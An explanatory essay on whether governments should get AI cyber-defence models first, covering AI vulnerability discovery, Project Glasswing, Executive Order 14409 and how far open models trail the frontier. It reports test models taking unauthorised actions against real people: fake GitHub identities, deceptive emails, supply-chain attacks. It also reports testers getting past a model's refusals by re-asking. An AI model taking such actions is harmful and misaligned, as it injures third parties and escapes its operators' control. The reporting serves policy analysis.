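# Should governments get AI cyber-defence tools first? The case for and against state-led vulnerability discovery

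## Software vulnerabilities, patches and what AI has changed

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files or taking control of a machine. All large programs contain such mistakes. For decades only a small number of specialists, working for software companies, governments or criminals, could find the serious ones. In the spring of 2026 AI models began to find them in very large numbers in the operating systems and browsers that most people use, and a dispute followed over who should have these models first. Some argue that governments should, or that states should search for flaws themselves and make sure they are fixed before attackers can use them. Judging that view requires knowing what happens to a flaw from the time it is written until it is fixed on every computer.

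### The life of a flaw

FFmpeg is a free code library for reading and writing video, and nearly every large service that handles video relies on it. When it decodes a frame in the common H.264 format, it keeps a table of which section of the frame (a "slice") each small block of pixels belongs to, and the number 65,535 in that table means "no slice". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice reaches that number. But someone can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and because numbering starts at zero, the last is slice 65,535. The program then treats an empty position as a real neighbour and writes data outside the memory that belongs to it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, trace the mistake to 2003 and date the vulnerability to 2010, when a rewrite of the surrounding code made the mistake dangerous.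 They work at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, one of which found the flaw sixteen years after the rewrite. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

For those sixteen years the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch because nobody who could fix it knows about it. Anyone who found it could have kept quiet and tried to use it, but they would also have needed an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that turns the flaw into access or damage. The research group Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and building an exploit as separate capabilities. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to build a working exploit from it.

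A finder who wants a flaw fixed normally tells the maintainer, the person or group responsible for the software, in private and publishes only later. This is called coordinated disclosure. According to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, around 45 days after the patch. The delay gives the maintainer time to write the fix and users time to install it. It also leaves a period in which only a few people know about the flaw, every machine running the software is exposed, and somebody else may find the flaw independently (rediscovery). Rediscovery does happen. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public record of its findings and counted 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported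 them.

A patch removes the vulnerability only from systems on which someone installs it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. By comparing the old code with the new, a skilled person can work out what was wrong and write an exploit against everyone who has not yet updated. This used to take days to weeks for each flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind most of the events in this section, did it without human help, given only a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it. One such exploit, which gave an ordinary user complete control of a Linux machine, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed reports of flaws in Firefox private for several months after shipping a fix because some users are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos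 Preview* (2026).

So an attacker has an opening at every stage except the last. Before anyone else discovers the flaw, an attacker who has found it can exploit it. Between the report and the patch, an attacker can learn of the flaw through a leak or rediscover it. After the patch is released, an attacker can still exploit the flaw on machines whose operators have not yet installed the patch.

Publicly known flaws usually receive a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number, which gives everyone a shared name for the flaw. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. The count of CVE numbers is a poor measure of how many flaws exist. Mozilla grouped 316 flaws in one Firefox release under three CVE numbers, and other maintainers ship fixes without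 publishing any notice.

The number usually comes with a severity rating, from low to critical, often based on a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Organisations use the rating to decide what to fix first. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if normal behaviour such as visiting a web page can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and "low" if it is a nuisance, such as a harmless crash. A flaw rated high may still not be enough on its own for an attacker to take over the browser. Firefox runs the code that displays web pages inside a confined process called a sandbox, and an attacker generally has to chain several exploits to get out of it. Mozilla assumes that any serious memory error could be exploited, so it usually spends its time finding more flaws instead of building exploits to test them.

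### Why the same search serves both sides

Attackers and defenders search a program for the same flaws and differ only in what they do after finding one, so a tool that helps one side search will help the other. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

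Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of randomly generated inputs to make it crash. When the first large-scale fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard way for defenders to secure open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course in the long run, because defenders will be able to fix flaws before new code ships. They concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release the models carelessly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a specialist must still work out whether the crash is useful. Mythos Preview can do that part too. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it one evening for a way to run their own code on a remote machine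 and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

### How a model searches code

Earlier attempts to use language models for this work went badly. Mozilla tried having models such as GPT-4 read high-risk code and point out vulnerabilities, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical. Only a few months before the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers saw AI-written bug reports mainly as a nuisance, because they took little effort to produce but a long time to refute.

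The main change was that the model could now run the program and test its own guesses. Engineers place it in a "harness", software that gives it tools and a workspace, and let it act as an agent, choosing its own next step. In a simple version described by Carlini and colleagues, the program and its source code sit in a container cut off from the internet. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords gets a 5. Many copies of the model then search the files, starting with the highest ranked, each taking a different file so that they do not all find the same flaw. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to check, adding debugging code where needed. It repeats this until it either concludes that there is no flaw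 or writes a report with a demonstration and steps to reproduce the problem. Finally, another copy checks whether the reported flaw is real and important enough to pursue, which filters out errors that would affect one user in a million.

Confirming a memory error is almost automatic. A tool called AddressSanitizer monitors the running program and raises an alarm when the program accesses memory it should not, so a false report from the model triggers no alarm. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. No such alarm exists for other kinds of mistake, such as a faulty check on who may read what, so reports of those will probably be less accurate.

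Searching for vulnerabilities with AI costs little compared with expert labour. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

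Mozilla's experience also shows how much work is needed besides running the model. Its engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing systems and spread the search over many temporary machines, each assigned to a particular file. They then had to connect the search to the process of discarding duplicates, judging urgency, and writing, testing and releasing fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

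### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. The named partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The partners were to search for vulnerabilities in their own systems and the open-source code they depend on. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

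On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had hardly covered. On 6 October Anthropic moved the existing members into one tier of a wider Cyber Verification Program, through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models. By then these included Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

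The best-documented results come from Firefox. Version 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with finding: 180 of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some had been in the code for 15 or 20 years. Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes, according to the Mozilla announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), and Anthropic has described the difference as a more than tenfold gain. That comparison somewhat overstates the model's improvement, because Mozilla had also greatly improved its own methods between the two efforts and credits both the model and the methods for the increase.

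Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders cannot check these numbers because the companies have not published the flaws.

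Anthropic's own search of open-source software is easier to follow because the company keeps a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, noted that on 22 May it showed 1,596 flaws reported to the maintainers of 281 projects and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by its Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (a later section discusses this backlog). Of the reported flaws, 3,225 were sent without outside review and may include false alarms. Anthropic lowered some totals between October and November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated one another (Anthropic, 2026, *About this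 dashboard*).

The flaws' severity is less certain than their existence. In April, reviewers hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, and they confirmed that rating for 62%. In August, Garrity compared the model's ratings with those of the maintainers, who know their software best. Among findings rated by both, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These are different sets of findings, so they do not show a trend, but they suggest that where the model supplied the rating, about half to two-thirds of the flaws in the headline "high or critical" counts are that severe. Garrity also found that the published dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the detailed published ledger listed 202 as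 fixed.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, goes further in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He says it is simply untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. His claim about finding vulnerabilities has some merit, and Anthropic's own staff partly concede it. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The evidence for a jump in ability is stronger for exploits. Given the same set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though the test setup lacked the browser's sandbox. Epoch AI also judged the model a major advance in exploit development after collecting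 about fifteen cyber benchmarks.

### How capable the models are now

Independent measurement comes mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Besides short exercises, it uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. According to The Decoder, the model starts with no passwords on a network of around 20 machines and has to find vulnerabilities, steal login details and move across the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

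In April AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and also failed at Cooling Tower. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level exercises and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. No model could do any of those exercises before April 2025. ThreatCluster's summary of AISI's findings, *AI Models Achieve Breakthroughs in Autonomous Cybersecurity Tasks*, reported that in further tests published by May, Mythos Preview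 finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

These ranges are easier than real targets because no defenders are watching the network and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

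OpenAI has since passed this level, by its own assessment. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company designated GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its safety framework. Some support for the rating comes from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a testing firm that evaluated the model together with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, meaning the outside code that a target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anyone who receives such a tool for defence will therefore also have to prevent it from acting without authorisation.

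Two companies had models of this class within months of each other, and Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many more to have them within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best defensive tools. About fifty had them in April. Anthropic had discussed the model's capabilities with US officials, but the company ran the programme and chose its members. Should a private developer make that choice, or should a government have the tools first, or at least a say in who does? The US government has since partly answered this in Executive Order 14409.

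## What "governments first" can mean

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, offers the US government early access to some AI models and a role in choosing who gets them next. Early access does not mean that the government will use the models to find software flaws, or that anyone will fix the flaws it finds. "Governments first" can mean any of four arrangements, and each puts the burden on different people.

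### Four arrangements

First use means that a government may use a model before other users. The AI developer has to give the government working access to an unreleased product, trust it to protect that product from theft, and make its own customers wait. First use does not specify the purpose, so the government might search its own networks for flaws, prepare attacks on other people's networks, or only measure what the model can do.

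First notice means that a government hears of a vulnerability before the public or other defenders do, whether or not an AI model found it. It requires the people who find flaws or make software to report them to the state, which then knows about a flaw before a patch exists. An AI developer is affected only when its own models find flaws, as Anthropic's did by the thousand.

Choice of recipients means that a government helps decide which organisations get early access to a model. The developer has to show officials its list and may have to change it.

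In state-led vulnerability discovery, a public body searches software for flaws, or directs and pays for the search, and makes sure maintainers can fix them. An AI developer may only have to provide an account on ordinary terms. The state has to supply the engineers and computing time, and maintainers have to deal with the reports.

Any of these can exist without the rest. A government that uses its early access to run tests has first use but may find nothing that anyone could patch. A ministry can collect reports of flaws without an AI model. A public body that rents a model on the day of its general release can search open-source libraries that nobody else has paid to check. The federal government was already choosing recipients in June 2026, before the Order's procedure existed. According to RANE (2026), a firm that analyses political risk, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure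 from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Officials could have vetted the organisations without running the models. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default.

An argument for one arrangement may not support another. If officials need warning of what a new model can do, that is a reason to let them test it early, but not to let them decide which banks receive it. If the problem is that volunteers maintain important software and cannot afford to search it for vulnerabilities, public money would help, but early access for an intelligence agency might not.

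### Three strategies for access

How many people get a model is a separate question from who decides. In 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview, proponents of differential access, the idea of giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than others, set out three strategies for how widely to share a model: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Their advice was mainly for developers. Under their scheme, a developer scores its model's skills in each area of cyber work from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score. The higher that score, the fewer people should have access. Safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests can lower the effective score and so allow wider access.

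Promote Access suits models of modest ability. The developer opens the model to everyone, perhaps even publishing it for download, and encourages defenders to adopt it. A government can fund and encourage adoption, for example by subsidising start-ups that build security products for water or power companies, but it gets no priority over other users. The drawback is that nobody monitors what users do with the model.

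Manage Access sorts users into tiers. Makers of operating systems and large security companies might get the model with few safeguards, because they can protect it and millions of people depend on their products. Smaller security firms and researchers might be able to use it to show that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan a whole attack, and everyone else would get the restricted version. A government agency's tier would be set, like a company's, by how well it guards its own systems and how much depends on it. The agency would also need a model suited to its job. A national emergency response team, for instance, has more use for a model that detects attacks than for one that finds obscure flaws in code. The vetting takes staff and time, and defenders with few resources, such as schools and small hospitals, tend to end up in the lower tiers.

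Deny by Default is for models that could give a minor criminal the abilities of a state. Only a few chosen defenders get access, and in the most extreme form only the developer and governments do. No other version of the three strategies puts governments as such ahead of all other defenders. In one proposal of this kind, the model's operator, possibly a government, attacks other organisations' systems as a service, imitating a hostile state to show those organisations where they are weak. Even this strategy, the strictest of the three, is meant to help defenders, so a government that kept the model to itself and helped nobody would not be serving the restriction's purpose. Proponents call the strategy's drawback an "offensive overhang", in which most defenders go without the tools while hostile states build or steal their own.

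Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default and had moved towards Manage Access by October, when Anthropic made it part of a wider programme. Anthropic made the access decisions at both stages. The Order changes who makes them more than it changes how many organisations get access.

### Section 3 of the Order, clause by clause

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design an early-access system. The NSA gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, while CISA protects civilian government networks.

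Clause (a) of the Order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires these agencies to develop a classified benchmark to measure what a model can do in cyber operations. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although it already ran a voluntary programme for evaluating models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026).

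A developer cannot look up a secret threshold, so clause (b)(i) lets it ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

Only clause (b)(ii) offers the government first use. Developers can give it access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from release to those partners, who get the model before the public does. Press accounts, including Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, instead counted back from public release. The government's exclusive period lasts at most 30 days, but the public may wait much longer. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the Order does not define "trusted partner", set a length for the partners' early access or set the terms on which anyone else may have the model. It is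 also unclear whether the government must give up its access after day 30.

Clause (b)(ii) also leaves open what officials may do with the model in the meantime. It makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, nondisclosure and "use", but leaves the agencies to work out the details with developers. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the purpose as strengthening cybersecurity and promoting secure innovation, which is broad enough to cover both testing and defence. Section 2 provides for defensive use more plainly. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".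 It does not give them priority over anyone else.

Under clause (b)(iii), developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. Officials have a say in the selection but no express veto, and the clause does not cover what happens if the two sides disagree.

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, but officials keep the powers they have under other laws. Later in June the administration put export controls on Fable, a public version of Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary,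 warned that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and reputational damage.

Critics on both the left and the right have gone further. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that it is voluntary in name only. The events of June give them some support, since OpenAI changed its release plans under pressure even though there was no licensing law. But that pressure came before the section 3 framework was finished, and export controls rest on a different legal authority. The June events are good evidence that the government can influence a release, but weaker evidence that it has punished a company for staying out of the section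 3 process. No such case is public.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30. Trump had planned to sign the Order in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" and feared it would hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Technology companies had lobbied against parts of the text, and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had objected to him in person, according to media reports cited by Business Standard. No official has publicly said that these reported reasons for the postponement also led to the shorter period, but they plausibly explain it, because each day of review delays a product.

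Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 affects its use for defence. Maintainers customarily have 90 days after a flaw is reported before the finder publishes it. Under a 90-day review, an agency that reported a flaw on the first day could have let that whole period run before any other partner received the model. Under a 30-day review, the last 60 days fall after the agency's exclusive access has ended. A government that only wants to test the model loses much less from the cut.

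### The unpublished framework

The framework that clause (b) called for exists, but the public cannot read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies completed it by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The Order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but does not classify the framework, and outsiders had expected to see it. The official replied that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it.

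On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Most of what is known about its contents comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. In their account, published in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download it, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the exclusive period is stricter than anything in the Order, because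 the company would also partly lose the use of its model while officials had it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes sense for a test, since a rating of an early version may not hold for the finished one. It also means the government gets little more than the 30 days' notice of a new capability.

The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. Nolan pointed out that the models that worry Washington most include downloadable ones from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not far behind the American leaders. Anyone can download an open model on the day it is released, so a government can use it first only if the developer agrees to hand it over beforehand. The framework does not cover how an open developer would do that.

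It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both can be true, because a company may accept terms in a meeting without signing anything that the government publishes. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that companies officials had not briefed might have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen.

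The clearest sign of use came in September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, so there may have been other reviews. But a review tests a model, so Altman's remark is not evidence that any agency has used one to find and fix flaws ahead of other defenders.

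The list of trusted partners is equally unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described strong demand from companies for a place in the programme and confusion about how it works. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the administration had still not released the framework. Its open questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the American government's early access might end that of an ally such as the United Kingdom.

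### What changed in the autumn

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about how companies police themselves. The signatories promised four layers of control, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies monitor their models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it again, and an independent board committee reads the audits and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and does not oblige companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

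None of these four layers gives the government early access to a model, notice of a flaw or a say over recipients. The accord therefore added another set of promises alongside section 3 without replacing it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's commentary, read it as a move in the opposite direction to the June Order, away from government scrutiny and back to the companies. The accord might still affect first use indirectly, because officials who trust a company's auditors have less reason to spend 30 days with its model. However, nobody in the administration has announced such a change.

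On 4 October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. The group first met in late October, and its agenda included how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

Congress could change more by passing the FRONTIER Act, a bill first sponsored by members of both parties that would put the oversight of advanced models under civilian leadership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the Democrats won both chambers in November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The reported changes concern incident reports, audits and state laws. At the start of December the bill had not become law,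 and section 3 remained the basis for early access.

### Testing a model and defending with it

The US government was testing unreleased models well before the Order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made agreements in May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards and other research. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that the public could not yet use.

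Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. A refusal would show only that the safeguards worked. Semafor expected the August framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. If it does, the government's 30 days would be a longer or more secret version of those evaluations, with the NSA's director deciding which models to include.

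An evaluator measures what a model can do, preferably with tasks that are easy to score, and produces a rating. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in such a test, which did not make any real company safer. A defender looks for flaws in software that people use and then gets them patched. Mozilla found that this takes a great deal of human work besides running the model. A testing office normally does not maintain the affected software and cannot ship a fix for it.

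Testing can still help defence. Officials can use a rating to decide whether to hurry, and a developer can use it to decide how widely to release a model. Evaluators who point a model at current versions of real software may also find zero-days. The government then holds these flaws even if it wasn't looking for them, and section 3 contains no rule on passing them to maintainers.

Testing without safeguards is also risky. In evaluations by the AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to Nolan. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. It attributes the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count overstates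 the number of separate failures. But a government that asks for early access to the least restricted version of a model also becomes responsible for containing it.

### Four cases

The table applies the distinctions to four existing arrangements.

| Case | First use | First notice | Choice of recipients | State-led discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | No | No | No, Anthropic chose | No |
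| Executive Order 14409 | Yes, if the developer agrees | Not required | Shared with the developer | Yes, through a clearinghouse |
| China's reporting rule | No | Yes, by law | No | No |
| The UK's scans of its own code | Not needed | No | No | Yes, for government code |

Glasswing was differential access under private control. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) lists the US government among those who could test Mythos Preview, though it calls the April model Mythos 5, the name of a later model. Even if the list is right, the government got access alongside companies, with no exclusive period. Business Standard reported that the administration was trying to get Mythos to more federal agencies so that they could check their networks. The government was thus a customer asking for more access. It was also divided, with the Defense Secretary moving to remove Anthropic's products from military work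 after a dispute over contract terms while the NSA kept working with the company.

The Order is the only one of the four cases to combine several arrangements. Section 3 offers the government first use of new models and a say in choosing recipients, while a clearinghouse under section 2 is meant to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. Either part could operate without the other. The clearinghouse could search software with generally released models even if every developer declined to hand over its models early, and the NSA could still receive each new model for 30 days if the clearinghouse found nothing.

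China's rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the state, whether a person or a machine found them. The government learns about the flaws but gains no claim on AI models.

The British scans show that a government can lead vulnerability discovery with little priority over anyone else. When it searches its own code, it is both the finder and the maintainer, so it doesn't need a law requiring others to report flaws to it or a say in who else may use the model. It can start with any tool it can buy, and it has the authority to install the patches.

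## The argument from a head start over attackers

The usual case for giving a government, or any other defender, a powerful model some months before attackers have it is that the defender can find flaws and get them fixed first. Attackers who search the same software later will then find fewer flaws. A government does not need this head start to benefit from scanning its own code.

The argument has three premises:

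1. Attackers will soon have comparable tools.
2. The flaws that defenders find and fix now are flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.
3. The fixes reach enough systems before attackers catch up.

None of the three claims refers to governments. If all three hold, they support early access for whoever can get flaws fixed soonest, which might be a government, a software company or a volunteer who maintains a code library.

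### How far behind attackers are

Criminals and spies do not disclose their tools, so researchers measure the best open-weight models as a proxy for what attackers have. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on private machines and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. When an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the head start over attackers in general has ended, though some attackers may have caught up sooner.

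In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The institute matched two leading Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models that had similar results. On 70 short exercises GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, but similar in overall ability to a model six months older.

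The open models were also cheap. A long run on one of AISI's cyber ranges cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. More seriously, every closed model in these matches predates April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

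At first it looked as if they might need longer. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reported that the leading American models could run any code an attacker chose in 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3 never could, although CAISI put its average progress towards a working exploit at 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. Its ability was uneven, since it did finish The Last Ones once in ten attempts.

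Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the unevenness. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a model trained on its models' answers would learn a lot about programming but little about exploits. If this is right, the safeguards on public models lengthen the head start a little by keeping distilled models from learning the most dangerous skills.

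Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai judged the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A Swedish report, Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410. Chance alone could produce a difference this small. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in late August. By this one measure, the first members of Project Glasswing had a head start of a little under five months.

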